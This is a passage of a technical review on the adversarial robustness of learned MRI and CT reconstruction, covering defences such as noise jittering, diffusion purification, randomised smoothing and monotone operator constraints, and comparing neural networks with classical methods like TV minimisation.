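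*MRBench* (Xu, Gatidis and Küstner, 2026) compared three large pretrained MRI models under changes that occur in practice, mainly on heart scans from 65 patients. More noise made the images gradually worse. Recording fewer lines in the centre of k-space could make a model fail outright if the model needed those lines to estimate the coil sensitivities. The most accurate model under one condition was not necessarily the most stable when conditions changed. The paper did not study min-max training, but its results give little reason to expect that a model robust to one change will be robust to the others.

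Robustness sometimes carries over to perturbations not seen in training. In the deblurring experiments of *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems*, a U-Net trained with Gaussian perturbations and a single type of blur also did better than an ordinary U-Net on photon noise and on four new blurs, including motion blur. The Wasserstein ball also contains every norm-bounded attack, because moving each measurement by at most $\epsilon$ gives a mean squared displacement of at most $\epsilon^2$. A network with a low worst-case error over the ball therefore also has a low robust risk. This holds only if the worst case is the exact maximum, not an approximation based on a few random samples.

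Training a network not to miss features may make it less robust to norm-bounded perturbations, because restoring faint details, like the lesion in the earlier example, requires amplifying their traces in the data. Calivá and colleagues did not attack their networks with norm-bounded perturbations, so it is unknown how much stability the networks lost as their miss rates fell.

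## Can cheaper defences match min-max training?

Min-max training takes a lot of computation because every step needs harmful perturbations, either from a gradient search or from an adversary network. Jittering replaces them with fresh random noise, which takes almost no computation to generate. It makes networks that remove noise from photographs as robust as training on gradient attacks does, and it provides part of the benefit for MRI and deblurring. Other defences clean up the input, average over noisy copies, or limit how strongly the network can respond. Their results are harder to judge, partly because a fair test has to attack the complete system, including the defence.

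### Training on noiseless data

Genzel and colleagues jitter their networks by adding new Gaussian noise to every measurement in each epoch, at a random strength between zero and a set maximum. To test the effect, they trained two copies of an unrolled network to reconstruct handwritten digits from 300 Gaussian measurements, one with jittering and one on noiseless data. When they attacked both, the error of the copy trained without noise rose sharply once the perturbation reached about 15% of the norm of the data, while the jittered copy showed no such jump. The curves come from a single digit, so 15% is not a general threshold, but a test that stopped at 10% might well have missed the failure.

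They found a similar result in CT, with a U-Net that cleans up filtered back-projections from 60 views. Under a 1% perturbation, the copy trained without noise amplified distortions barely visible in its input, while the copy trained with jittering produced a clearly better image.

Genzel and colleagues liken noiseless training to an "inverse crime". Researchers in inverse problems use this term when a method recovers an image perfectly from noiseless simulated data but would be highly unstable on real data. Using real scans does not automatically avoid the problem. MRI researchers often start from a complete scan $\tilde{y}$, which contains noise, and calculate the training image from it as $x = A_{\text{full}}^{-1}\tilde{y}$, where $A_{\text{full}}$ is the matrix of the complete scan. They then imitate an accelerated scan by keeping only some of the data, $y = P\tilde{y}$. Since the accelerated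 scan has the matrix $A = PA_{\text{full}}$,

$$Ax = PA_{\text{full}}A_{\text{full}}^{-1}\tilde{y} = P\tilde{y} = y$$

The training pair therefore fits the noiseless model exactly. The measurements still contain the scanner's noise, but the target image contains the same noise, so the network learns to treat every measured value as fully accurate.

This qualifies a suggestion by Krainovic and colleagues that training on real data gives some robustness because such data often contain slight noise. The noise can only add robustness if the training image doesn't contain it too.

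### The optimal robust denoiser

Krainovic and colleagues explain why random noise can protect against a perturbation that it almost never resembles. They do so for denoising, where $A$ is the identity and the image lies in a known subspace. Let the image have energy 1, let $N$ be the energy of the ordinary noise inside the subspace, and let the attacker have a budget of $\epsilon$. They prove that the best symmetric linear denoiser projects the data onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a shrinkage factor $\alpha$.

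The factor comes from a short calculation. Before the attack, the denoiser has lost a share $1-\alpha$ of the image and kept a share $\alpha$ of the noise, so its error has a typical size of $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2N}$. The worst perturbation points in the same direction as this error and adds $\alpha\epsilon$ to it. The robust risk is therefore

$$\Big(\alpha\epsilon + \sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2N}\Big)^2$$

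and the best factor is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+N}\left(1-\epsilon\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+N-\epsilon^2}}\right)$$

if $\epsilon$ is below 1. With a larger budget, the attacker can cancel the whole image, and the best denoiser returns zero. (Krainovic and colleagues saw the same switch to zero in U-Nets that they trained on very large perturbations.) The difficult part of the proof is to show that no other symmetric matrix does better, and the result is exact only in the limit of many dimensions.

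For $N = 0.04$ and $\epsilon^2 = 0.3$, the factor falls from 0.96 without an attacker to 0.84 with one. This lowers the robust risk by about 8%, from 0.52 to 0.48, but raises the clean error by 40%, as calculated earlier. In this example, the ordinary denoiser was already fairly robust, so the gain is small compared with the increase in clean error.

Jittering can reach the same factor. If training adds noise with energy $W$ inside the subspace, the denoiser that minimises the ordinary squared error has

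$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+N+W}$$

Any factor below $1/(1+N)$ corresponds to some $W$, so we only need to choose the right $W$. In the example, $W$ is 0.15, which is almost four times the energy of the ordinary noise and half the attacker's squared budget. If $N$ is zero, the formula gives $\alpha = 1$ for every budget below 1, and it is best not to jitter.

Jittering can match the optimal robust denoiser because a denoiser applies the same gain to every direction in the subspace, so only one gain has to be right. When the singular values differ, the optimal robust solver needs a different gain for each of them. Jittering can adjust only the noise level, and its filter generally has a slightly different shape from the one in Conjecture 1. In a simulation with linearly decaying singular values, Krainovic and colleagues found a small gap in robust risk between jittering and the optimal robust solver,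 even at the best noise level.

Single-coil MRI is also one of these harder cases, because undersampled measurements capture some directions found in real images much more weakly than others.

### Jittering in deep networks

Krainovic and colleagues then used U-Nets to compare ordinary training, jittering and adversarial training by projected gradient ascent on the same three tasks: noise removal, deblurring and single-coil MRI. They trained on about 34,000 photographs and 31,000 knee slices. The budgets went up to 55% of the data's norm for photographs and 17% for MRI. For each budget, they chose the jittering level with the lowest robust risk on validation data.

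The results follow the linear theory quite well. In noise removal, the jittered networks were as robust as the adversarially trained ones and more accurate on unattacked images, by a margin that grew with the budget. In deblurring and MRI, jittering made the networks much less sensitive than ordinary training did, but adversarial training gave a lower robust risk. Jittering for large budgets also produced smoother images, most noticeably in deblurring. Smoothing may remove small lesions, which could matter more to a doctor than the average error.

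Cost is the main attraction. Krainovic and colleagues measured it only for noise removal:

| Training method | GPU hours | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.0 | 9,523 MiB |
| Jittering | 3.0 | 9,523 MiB |
| Adversarial, 3 search steps | 9.7 | 9,971 MiB |

The difference would be larger with the 10 or 30 steps that MRI studies use instead of three. But the table leaves out the time needed to find the right jittering level, which requires training a network at each candidate level. With four candidates, jittering takes longer than a single adversarial run. The same networks can be used for every budget, though, whereas adversarial training must be repeated for each one. For noise removal, the theory also predicts the best level well, so developers could skip most of the search for it.

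A related method shows what jittering does to a deep network. For small noise $w$ with variance $\sigma_w^2$ in each measurement,

$$\mathbb{E}_w\|f(y+w)-x\|_2^2 \approx \|f(y)-x\|_2^2 + \sigma_w^2\|J\|_F^2$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared singular values of the network's Jacobian, in other words of all its squared gains. Jittering thus puts a price on every gain, including the largest one, which the attacker uses. A single noise vector hardly touches the most sensitive direction, but training averages over a great many of them.

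Jacobian regularisation adds this penalty to the loss directly. In a test on greyscale photographs, it made networks about as robust as jittering did, but clean error was slightly higher and each epoch took four times as long. It did not smooth the images, so the smoothing seen with jittering probably comes from large noise, for which the approximation fails. Networks trained with weight decay were less robust and less accurate than those trained with jittering.

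Krainovic and colleagues cite a contrary result from Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller (2022), who found that a deblurring network called DeepWiener remained sensitive to adversarial perturbations even though its training included jittering. The noise levels in that training were constant rather than tuned to the attack, and the attack limited the change to each pixel rather than the overall norm of the perturbation. Deblurring also involves very small singular values, and in theory jittering should fall short on such tasks. The two results are therefore compatible, but DeepWiener shows that adding some noise in training does not guarantee robustness.

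None of these studies compared jittering with an adversary network. A thorough gradient search should find perturbations at least as harmful as those an adversary network finds. In noise removal, jittering works as well as training with that search, so an adversary network would probably be little better than jittering. In MRI and CT it might still be better, but at about three times the computation.

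### Purifying the input

In *Robust Physics-based Deep MRI Reconstruction Via Diffusion Purification*, Alkhouri, Liang and colleagues (2023) use a diffusion model to clean the input of MoDL, an unrolled MRI network. They add enough Gaussian noise to the zero-filled image to mask the perturbation, use the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps, and pass the result to MoDL. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the anatomy, so they settled on 150 of the model's 500 steps.

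The table gives the average PSNR, in decibels, for 64 knee images at fourfold acceleration. "Smoothing" means averaging MoDL's output over 10 noisy copies of the data. Adversarial training used a 30-step search.

| Defence | No attack | Attack on the network | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.74 | 24.78 | 7.96 |
| Smoothing | 32.62 | 26.40 | 6.22 |
| Adversarial training | 32.22 | 30.40 | 1.82 |
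| Purification | 33.55 | 33.25 | 0.30 |

Adversarial training recovered most of the image quality lost to the attack, but reduced quality on clean data by half a decibel. The loss was larger on brain scans, at 1.44 decibels, or roughly 39% more squared error. Purification did better in every comparison, and it also worked on brain scans even though its diffusion model was trained only on knee scans.

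However, the comparison favours purification, because the attack in the table targeted MoDL without accounting for the purifier. Alkhouri and colleagues also attacked the two together, and report that this lowered the PSNR only slightly further. That is encouraging, but such an attack is hard to do well because it has to back-propagate through 150 denoising steps. Each step adds its own random noise, so the gradient from one run may be a poor guide to the next.

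The other problem is that the defence includes more than purification. Alkhouri and colleagues also fine-tuned MoDL on 3,000 purified images, after adding Gaussian noise to the images' measurements, which is a form of jittering. Without fine-tuning, purification was only slightly better than adversarial training. They did not test a MoDL network trained with jittering alone, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gain comes from the noise.

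"Purification" may also not be an accurate name for this method. At every denoising step, the method corrects the image using the perturbed measurements, because it has no others. In single-coil MRI, this correction makes the image fit the perturbed data exactly. Since it is also the last operation in the algorithm, the perturbation remains in the sampled part of k-space, and the diffusion model changes only how the null space is filled. The experiments used 15 coils, where the correction moves the image towards the perturbed data without matching them exactly. Changing the null space may well be useful, since a network's errors there cause much of the damage in MRI, but the method then depends on the diffusion model to fill in the missing anatomy correctly.

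Alkhouri and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and perturbed images closer together. The theorem doesn't quantify how close they are after 150 steps or bound the error of the final reconstruction.

### Combining a network with compressed sensing

*Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* proposes a scheme called ACID (Analytic Compressed Iterative Deep), which uses an existing network without retraining it. It repeats the following steps, 100 times for CT and 300 times for MRI:

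1. Simulate the measurements that the current image would produce, and subtract them from the real ones.
2. Reconstruct an image from this difference with the network, and add a multiple of it to the current image.
3. Shrink the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, as in TV minimisation.

The argument for convergence assumes that the network's error is always smaller than the image it is meant to reconstruct. If the error is at most half as large, each round at least halves the part of the error that the scanner can record, and less than 0.1% of it is left after 10 rounds. This is a strong assumption, because after the first round the network reconstructs differences, which look nothing like the scans it was trained on. Convergence also does not guarantee stability. When the measurements contain a perturbation, the repeated corrections make the image fit the perturbation too,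 and only the sparsity step works against this.

The researchers adapted the attack to the defence by searching for perturbations that harm the whole ACID system, for two CT images with 50 views and three MRI images with 10% of k-space. These perturbations were larger than those that had damaged the networks on their own, yet the anatomy and the small text inserted in the images remained legible. Removing the network, the sparsity step or the repetition made the results clearly worse.

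Five images is a small sample, and the researchers tuned ACID separately for each test case. Its setting $\lambda$ ranged from 0.01 to 60. If the network's output scales with its input, the correction in step 2 is multiplied by $1/(1+\lambda)$, so this range runs from nearly the full correction to less than 2% of it. For one CT image, $\lambda$ was 0.76 without a perturbation and 14 with a perturbation aimed at the network. A hospital would not know whether a scan had been perturbed, so it could not choose $\lambda$ this way. A fair test would fix the settings in advance and attack many images.

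### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces a function $f$ with its average over noisy copies of the input:

$$g(y) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[f(y+w)\big]$$

In classification this gives provable protection, because a small change to the input can only slightly change the share of noisy copies that receive each label. It helps much less in reconstruction. As Krainovic and colleagues point out, smoothing has no effect on a linear solver, because the noise averages out and $g(y) = f(y)$. A linear solver with a gain of 100 therefore keeps that gain. Smoothing will also barely change a deep network that is nearly linear over the range of the added noise. This fits the improvement of only 1.6 decibels under attack in the table above.

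*SMUG* (2023) likewise found that smoothing the whole network is ineffective for MRI, and moved the smoothing inside it. The method applies to MoDL, which alternates between a denoising network $D$ and a data-consistency step:

$$x_{n+1} = (A^*A+\lambda I)^{-1}\big(A^*y + \lambda D(x_n)\big)$$

In every step, SMUG replaces $D(x_n)$ with the average of $D(x_n+w)$ over random noise $w$. It makes sense to concentrate on the denoiser because any strong amplification must involve it. In a direction with singular value $s$, the data-consistency step multiplies the measurements by $s/(s^2+\lambda)$, which is at most 0.5 for $\lambda = 1$, the setting Alkhouri and colleagues use.

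A longer paper, *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), extends the method to other unrolled networks, including E2E-VarNet, and attacks the k-space data instead of the image. It reports that SMUG was more robust than both adversarial training and smoothing the whole network. SMUG also performed better when the number of unrolled steps or the sampling rate differed from training. Without a defence, a MoDL network trained at fourfold acceleration gave worse images at twofold acceleration, even though it had twice as much data.

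Training accounts for part of SMUG's effect. Liang and colleagues first train the denoiser to remove Gaussian noise from good images. They then fine-tune the whole network with a loss that includes

$$\sum_n \mathbb{E}_w\|D(x_n+w) - D(x)\|_2^2$$

where $x$ is the true image. This penalises the denoiser if noise in any step changes its output, so it amounts to jittering inside the network. The averaging at test time comes on top, and it multiplies the denoiser's computation by the number of noisy copies. It also complicates the evaluation, since an attack has to differentiate through every average and use enough noisy copies to get a reliable gradient.

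### Lipschitz and monotone constraints

A limit on the network's gains protects against all perturbations, including those that no search has found. Parseval networks impose such a limit on each layer. Monotone operator learning (MOL), a method for MRI, imposes one on an iterative reconstruction as a whole. John, Chand and Jacob (2023), in *Local monotone operator learning using non-monotone operators*, use the iteration

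$$x_{k+1} = H(x_k) + A^*y$$

where $H$ contains a trained network and part of the data-consistency step. They require $H$ to shrink the distance between any two images by at least a factor of $1-m$, with $m$ between 0 and 1. The iteration then converges to an image that satisfies $x = H(x) + A^*y$. If a perturbation $\delta$ changes this image by $\Delta$, subtracting the two equations gives

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le (1-m)\|\Delta\|_2 + \|A^*\delta\|_2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|\Delta\|_2 \le \frac{\|A^*\delta\|_2}{m}$$

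With $m = 0.1$, no perturbation grows by more than a factor of 10. This bound covers every attack, so there is no need to adapt one to this defence.

The bound also limits how accurately the network can reconstruct features that barely affect the data. In the earlier example of a lesion whose single-coil data have a norm of only 0.1, a perfect reconstruction needs an amplification of 10, so $m$ can be at most 0.1. With $m = 0.5$, the images of the patients with and without the lesion can differ by at most 0.2, so the lesion appears at no more than about a fifth of its true strength. *Improved Model based Deep Learning using Monotone Operator Learning (MOL)* (2021) describes the same trade-off: a smaller $m$ improves performance but makes the method more sensitive. *Accelerated parallel MRI using memory efficient and robust monotone operator learning (MOL)* (2023) explains that a tighter limit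 makes the network a weaker denoiser.

Researchers have described this loss of accuracy differently. In their review, Heckel and colleagues write that MOL's constraint gives robustness "without sacrificing performance", while John and colleagues say that MOL performs worse than unrolled networks. (Jacob is an author of both.) The two statements seem to refer to different versions of the constraint. The strict version holds for all possible images, which developers can ensure by limiting each layer. It provides the full guarantee but reduces accuracy. The review describes a local version, which applies only near realistic images and reduces accuracy less, but the original proof does not cover it.

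For the local case, John and colleagues prove that if the constraint holds within a distance $r$ of the reconstructed image, the bound above holds for perturbations with $\|A^*\delta\|_2 \le mr$. A small $m$ weakens this guarantee in two ways, by allowing more amplification and by covering only smaller perturbations. To enforce the constraint, training has to search for the two nearby images for which $H$ shrinks the distance least. Because this is also a worst-case search, the local version loses much of its computational advantage over min-max training. The search can also miss the true worst case, and the bound would then not hold for the trained network.

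## Are neural networks more fragile than classical methods?

A defence is most valuable if it removes a weakness that classical methods don't share. The first studies attacked only networks, and one of them concluded that instability is typical of deep learning. Later studies attacked both kinds of method. They found that networks were about as robust as classical methods or more so in accelerated MRI, but clearly more fragile in low-dose CT.

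### Limited-angle CT

The dispute began with Huang, Würfl, Breininger and colleagues (2018), who tested a U-Net in *Some Investigations on Robustness of Deep Learning in Limited Angle Tomography*. Ordinary photon noise was enough to make the network misplace some of the anatomy in images that looked free of artefacts, with the skin shifted by up to 1 cm. Retraining on data with simulated photon noise reduced these errors, but adversarial perturbations still caused errors in the retrained network's images.

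Genzel and colleagues object that limited-angle CT is a special case because no method can reliably recover certain parts of the image. An edge is hard to recover if no measured ray runs along it. By the Fourier slice theorem, the missing views also leave a wedge of the image's Fourier transform unmeasured.

Wang and Zhong (2024), in *Robustness of data-driven approaches in limited angle tomography*, argue that networks can still stably recover more than filtered back-projection does. They prove that for images with enough energy outside most of the wedge, the data also control a thin strip just inside it. But for their images of ellipses, the constants in the proof allow a strip of only about 0.03 degrees on each side. The theorem also bounds a single image, whereas stability depends on the difference between two images, which may violate the energy condition even if both images satisfy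 it.

Wang and Zhong's experiments, which did not include adversarial attacks, are more encouraging than the theorem. A U-Net trained on ellipses restored many edges that filtered back-projection missed, and it also worked on a picture of two squares and on a clinical CT image. When they tested it on increasingly large discs, artefacts eventually appeared. They attribute this to large discs violating their condition, but by their own formulas larger discs satisfy it more easily, so the artefacts must have another cause.

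### Six published networks

Antun and colleagues made this a general criticism of deep learning. They ran up to three tests on each of six published networks. One searched for tiny harmful perturbations. Another added small but clearly visible details to the image, such as card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT", and checked whether they appeared in the reconstruction. The last gave the network more measurements than it had in training, which ought to improve the image. A dash in the table means they reported no result.

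| Network | Task | Tiny perturbations | Added details | More measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUTOMAP | single-coil MRI, 60% of k-space | severe artefacts | kept | not possible |
| Deep MRI | single-coil MRI, 33% | severe artefacts | kept | better images |
| Variational network | 15-coil MRI, 15% | severe artefacts | partly lost | no improvement |
| FBPConvNet, trained on medical images | CT, 50 views | clear artefacts | – | worse images |
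| FBPConvNet, trained on ellipses | CT, 50 views | – | lost | worse images |
| DAGAN | single-coil MRI, 20% | – | blurred | worse images |

Networks that did well on one of the first two tests tended to do badly on the other. This fits the theory, since a network must respond strongly to small changes in the data to reproduce faint details. For Deep MRI, the smallest perturbation was invisible and produced an image that was wrong but anatomically plausible, which is more dangerous than an obvious failure.

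Antun and colleagues compared the networks with a compressed-sensing method that combined a generalised form of total variation with shearlets, which describe an image by its edges at different scales and angles. This method's images barely changed under the perturbations computed for the networks. They took this as evidence that the networks were at fault, rather than the ill-conditioning of the problem. But they never searched for perturbations that would harm the compressed-sensing method itself.

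### Attacking TV minimisation as well

Genzel and colleagues did search for such perturbations. They trained more than 25 networks with jittering, which took over two years of GPU time. They then attacked the networks and TV minimisation with the same perturbation budgets. The table gives each budget as a percentage of the data's norm and the average error as a percentage of the image's norm.

| Images and measurements | Budget | TV minimisation | U-Net | Unrolled network |
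|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional signals, 100 Gaussian measurements of 256 values | 0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| | 6% | 17.2 | 18.3 | 16.4 |
| Handwritten digits, 300 Gaussian measurements of 784 pixels | 0 | 15.3 | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| | 10% | 50.9 | 25.1 | 18.1 |
| Ellipses, 40 radial lines of k-space | 0 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| | 3% | 10.0 | 10.9 | 9.4 |
| | 8% | 20.7 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Knee MRI scans, 50 radial lines of k-space | 0 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 7.1 |
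| | 2.5% | 13.0 | 9.8 | 9.2 |

Genzel and colleagues conclude that in every setting some networks are at least as robust as TV minimisation. At the largest budgets, the unrolled network had a lower error than TV minimisation in all four settings. The plain U-Net was slightly worse than TV minimisation on the signals and on the ellipses at 3%. TV minimisation beat every network at the smallest budgets on signals and ellipses. For example, at a budget of 0.5% on the ellipses, its error was 2.5%, compared with 2.8% for the unrolled network. The ellipse images suit TV minimisation almost perfectly because they consist of flat or gently shaded regions with few jumps.

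The networks had a clear advantage on the knee scans, which are the most relevant to medicine, but it might not last at larger perturbation budgets. When the budget rose from 2% to 2.5%, the errors of TV minimisation and the unrolled network both rose by 0.61 percentage points, and the error of a network based on Tiramisu, a refined U-Net, rose by 0.64.

The comparison favoured TV minimisation in two ways. Genzel and colleagues retuned it for every noise level, and for the ellipses they chose its setting using the test images. They also had to simplify the attack on it, as described earlier, so its true worst-case errors may be higher than those in the table.

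The experiments also show that adversarial perturbations affect classical methods much as they affect networks. With 8% random noise on the ellipses, the error was 5.5% for TV minimisation and 2.5% for the unrolled network. An adversarial perturbation of the same size raised these errors to 20.7% and 19.0%. These increases are consistent with the error bound from compressed sensing, because the constant in the bound can be large.

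The sampling pattern affected both kinds of method. When Genzel and colleagues replaced the radial lines with parallel vertical lines, as in the fastMRI challenge, TV minimisation and a network both produced line-shaped artefacts under attack, even though the scan recorded 23% of k-space instead of 17%. In this case, changing the sampling pattern might improve robustness more than changing the reconstruction method.

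For CT from 60 views, attacks took so much computation that Genzel and colleagues show only individual images and compare TV minimisation with just a U-Net. At a perturbation budget of 1%, the U-Net's errors were almost imperceptible. Individual examples can't establish that networks are as robust as TV minimisation in CT, and later averages suggest that they are less robust.

### The transfer test

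Under the largest perturbations, the networks' images of ellipses contained faint ellipses that were not in the original. These seem to have come from the perturbed measurements, rather than from the networks producing features that resemble their training images. When Genzel and colleagues gave TV minimisation the measurements they had perturbed to harm the unrolled network, the same false ellipses appeared. In CT, they were already visible in the filtered back-projection, before the U-Net had processed it.

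TV minimisation uses no training images, so it cannot have learned to produce ellipses. The attack must have added traces of ellipses to the measurements. In the earlier lesion example, this corresponds to adding $Ad$ to a healthy patient's data, after which any accurate method should show the lesion. Genzel and colleagues therefore conclude that the networks do not suffer from undesired instabilities.

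The test is good evidence for these particular artefacts, but the perturbation for the unrolled network was 8% of the norm of the data, which is not tiny, and the results are shown only as pictures of one image. The reverse test also gave a different result. Perturbations computed for TV minimisation made the TV images blocky and less sharp and added small dots, but did little harm to the networks' images.

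A test in which the artefact does not transfer is harder to interpret. In Antun and colleagues' experiments, perturbations that ruined the networks' images had little effect on the classical method's. The networks may have amplified something that had no physical meaning. But a classical method would also look stable if it smoothed away a weak trace, and it would then miss a real feature with the same trace. To tell these cases apart, one could add the artefact to the original image, simulate a new scan, and check whether the classical method's reconstruction shows it.

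### Four methods on multi-coil MRI

*Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel, 2021) compared four methods at fourfold acceleration with 15 coils: a U-Net, E2E-VarNet, a classical method that seeks an image with few large wavelet coefficients, and an untrained network called ConvDecoder. ConvDecoder starts from random weights and adjusts them until its output fits the measurements of a single scan, so it needs no training images.

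Darestani and colleagues computed perturbations for each of four methods on 10 knee images and applied every perturbation to all four. Each method was vulnerable to the perturbations computed for it. Those computed for the U-Net had a fairly mild effect on the wavelet method, and those computed for the wavelet method had a mild effect on the U-Net. Antun and colleagues had observed only the first of these two effects, so the two sets of results are compatible. Darestani and colleagues attacked the classical solver with a different optimisation method and without unrolling it, so their finding does not depend on the simplifications that Genzel and colleagues made.

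ConvDecoder appeared slightly more robust than the U-Net and the wavelet method, and E2E-VarNet slightly less. Darestani and colleagues warn against treating this as a ranking. The search may have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another. With only 10 images, small differences could also be due to chance.

They also tested two kinds of failure that need no adversary. The first came from using scans that differed from those used for training or tuning. They took methods developed on fastMRI knees and tested them on 18 knee scans from another collection, switched between knees and brains in both directions, and tested on the 100 most difficult of 995 fastMRI images. All four methods lost a similar amount of quality, including the untrained ones, whose settings still depend on the images used to tune them. The best method before a change usually stayed the best after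 it. But E2E-VarNet did badly on the other knee collection until the researchers matched the resolution by hand, and networks trained on knees left undersampling artefacts in some brain images.

The other test measured how well the methods reconstructed small abnormalities, the details that matter most to a doctor, in 22 annotated knee images. E2E-VarNet had the smallest error, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and the classical wavelet method. The methods ranked in the same order by overall image quality.

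### Low-dose CT

The strongest evidence against networks comes from low-dose CT. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Low dose CT Recovery*, Gandikota, Chandramouli and colleagues attacked filtered back-projection and TV minimisation along with the four networks. They limited the change in each detector reading to a percentage of the range of the readings. The table shows the average PSNR, in decibels, for a limit of 1%. They computed the common perturbation for all 100 images together.

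| Method | No attack | Separate perturbations | Common perturbation | Largest amplification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered back-projection | 30.4 | 25.2 | 22.9 | 15 |
| TV minimisation | 31.6 | 25.2 | 22.9 | 17 |
| Learned gradient descent | 34.6 | 21.1 | 18.4 | 30 |
| U-Net | 35.5 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 47 |
| iRadonMap (fully learned) | 33.9 | 18.0 | 15.6 | 44 |
| Learned primal-dual | 35.7 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 143 |

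Every network was better than the classical methods without an attack and worse than them under attack. The last column gives the largest ratio between the change in the image and the change in the data. Its value depends on the units of $A$, but it can still be compared between methods. The learned primal-dual network amplified a perturbation almost nine times as much as TV minimisation did. The classical methods and the networks ranked in the same order when the scan had only 200 views.

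The common perturbation did more damage than the separate ones, which points to a problem with the attack. This should be impossible if both searches succeed, because each image could use the common perturbation as its own. Filtered back-projection is linear, so a perturbation changes every patient's image in the same way, and the same perturbation changes every image the most. Yet the separate searches, with 20 steps and five restarts, produced about 40% less squared error than the common search, which made 500 passes over the images. The results for separate perturbations therefore make all the methods look more robust than they are. But the classical methods still lead the best network by 4.5 decibels under the common perturbation, so the stronger attack does not change the conclusion. For every method, the common perturbations caused almost the same loss of quality on 100 new images.

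Perturbations transferred between methods very differently than in the experiments by Genzel and colleagues. With a limit of 2.5%, the perturbations computed for TV minimisation reduced the PSNR of TV minimisation to 18.3 decibels and that of the U-Net to 16.9. Those computed for the U-Net reduced the U-Net's PSNR to 12.2 decibels but that of TV minimisation only to 21.4. The learned primal-dual network fell to 3.4 decibels under its own perturbations, which left all the other methods above 25. Its extreme fragility therefore comes mostly from the network itself, not from the data coming to resemble another patient's.

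Classical methods did no better against a more selective attack. Gandikota and colleagues tried to alter how a lung nodule looked, so as to change whether a second network classified it as malignant. They trained this second network to resist adversarial perturbations, so that the attack would have to change the nodule visibly. The attack succeeded for all 100 images with every reconstruction method, including filtered back-projection and TV minimisation. With the 1% limit, the typical change in a reading was only about 0.2% of the range, because a mask confined the perturbation to the data from around the nodule. The rest of the image barely changed. The perturbed reconstructions still fitted the original data well, so the same data were compatible with nodules that looked quite different.

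### Diffusion models and a comparison from 2026

The question needs asking separately for diffusion models, because they learn what images look like without learning to invert a particular scan. In *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues trained a diffusion model and two ordinary reconstruction networks on brain scans. The diffusion model adapted better than the other two to changes in how the scanner sampled k-space.

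The diffusion model that Han and colleagues tested evaluates its network 2,000 times for each image, so back-propagation through the whole process would take a lot of computation. They instead computed perturbations that attacked the two ordinary networks, and gave the perturbed data to the diffusion model. A perturbation of 1% of the norm of the data distorted the grey matter in the diffusion model's image. Larger perturbations left an artefact that resembled ordinary noise, which doctors may find hard to recognise as an error.

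Since Han and colleagues never computed a perturbation for the diffusion model itself, its worst-case error could be much larger. Some of the damage may also come from noise in general, and testing random perturbations of the same norm would show how much. Han and colleagues suggest that TV minimisation might be more robust, but they tested no classical method.

*Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026) found that learned methods were harder to attack than classical ones in a different field. It concerns scanners that build an image from reflected radio waves, which an attacker could target by transmitting a harmful signal. Hiding an object took an attack power of 4.6 for learned methods and 0.23 for classical ones. Replacing the object with another took 1.5 and 0.38, respectively. Despite the higher power, the attacks were also less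 convincing against the learned methods. These results do not contradict the CT findings, because the attacks aim for a particular false image, and a method can resist that and still produce an image that is badly damaged in some other way.

### Why do the results differ?

The studies differ most in whether they attacked the classical method directly. Antun and colleagues did not, and this alone could explain why their classical method looked immune. Genzel and colleagues and Gandikota and colleagues both attacked TV minimisation directly, so their disagreement must have another cause.

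Training without noise is another possible cause. Genzel and colleagues suspect that this is why Antun and colleagues' networks were unstable, and found in their own tests that it can cause such failures. But AUTOMAP was trained on data with white noise and still produced severe artefacts. The CT networks were also trained on data with photon noise. The sinograms of their clean reconstructions differed from the measured sinograms by about 1.5% of the range. Most of this difference is presumably photon noise, which would make the noise larger than the 1% perturbations that ruined their images.

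This is not so surprising, because even strong random noise contains little of the pattern that harms a network most. Genzel and colleagues also varied the noise level during training, while a low-dose CT dataset has a fixed photon count. The effect of training on noise therefore depends on the amount and type of noise.

The perturbation budgets differ as well. Antun and colleagues penalised the size of the change to the image, while the later studies limited the change to the data. In single-coil MRI these are almost the same, so the difference cannot explain much there. In CT, some studies limited the total norm of the change and others limited the change in each reading. A 1% change in nearly every reading amounts to at least about 1% of the norm of the data, and Genzel and colleagues used budgets of 1% and 2% for their CT images. The attacks limited by reading were therefore probably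 somewhat stronger than theirs, but not of a completely different size.

Researchers also measure damage differently. Antun and colleagues judged the images by eye, which can exaggerate the difference between an obvious artefact and a uniform loss of detail. Relative error, by contrast, can be the same for a slight blur across the whole image as for a false lesion. Standard scores can also rank methods differently. With the 8% budget on ellipses, TV minimisation had a larger relative error than the unrolled network but a better SSIM, 0.93 compared with 0.88. Genzel and colleagues explain that SSIM is less sensitive to the dots that the attack added to the TV images.

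Differences in how TV minimisation was tuned cannot explain why the two studies disagree. Genzel and colleagues adjusted it for each noise level, so it could smooth more strongly as the perturbation grew. A hospital could not do this, as with ACID's settings. Gandikota and colleagues used one fixed setting for all perturbation budgets, yet TV minimisation was still more robust than the networks. The tuning should have made TV minimisation look better in Genzel and colleagues' study, but it did worse there.

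The imaging problem itself may account for much of the remaining difference in stability. In the low-dose CT experiments, the classical methods were stable partly because they were inaccurate. Filtered back-projection cut off the high frequencies, and TV minimisation was 3.9 decibels worse than the U-Net on clean data. The networks restored more fine detail, which CT measures relatively weakly, and restoring it requires a high gain that also amplifies perturbations. This trade-off between accuracy and stability did not hold on handwritten digits, where TV minimisation was less accurate and less stable than every network because its assumption about the images fit them poorly.

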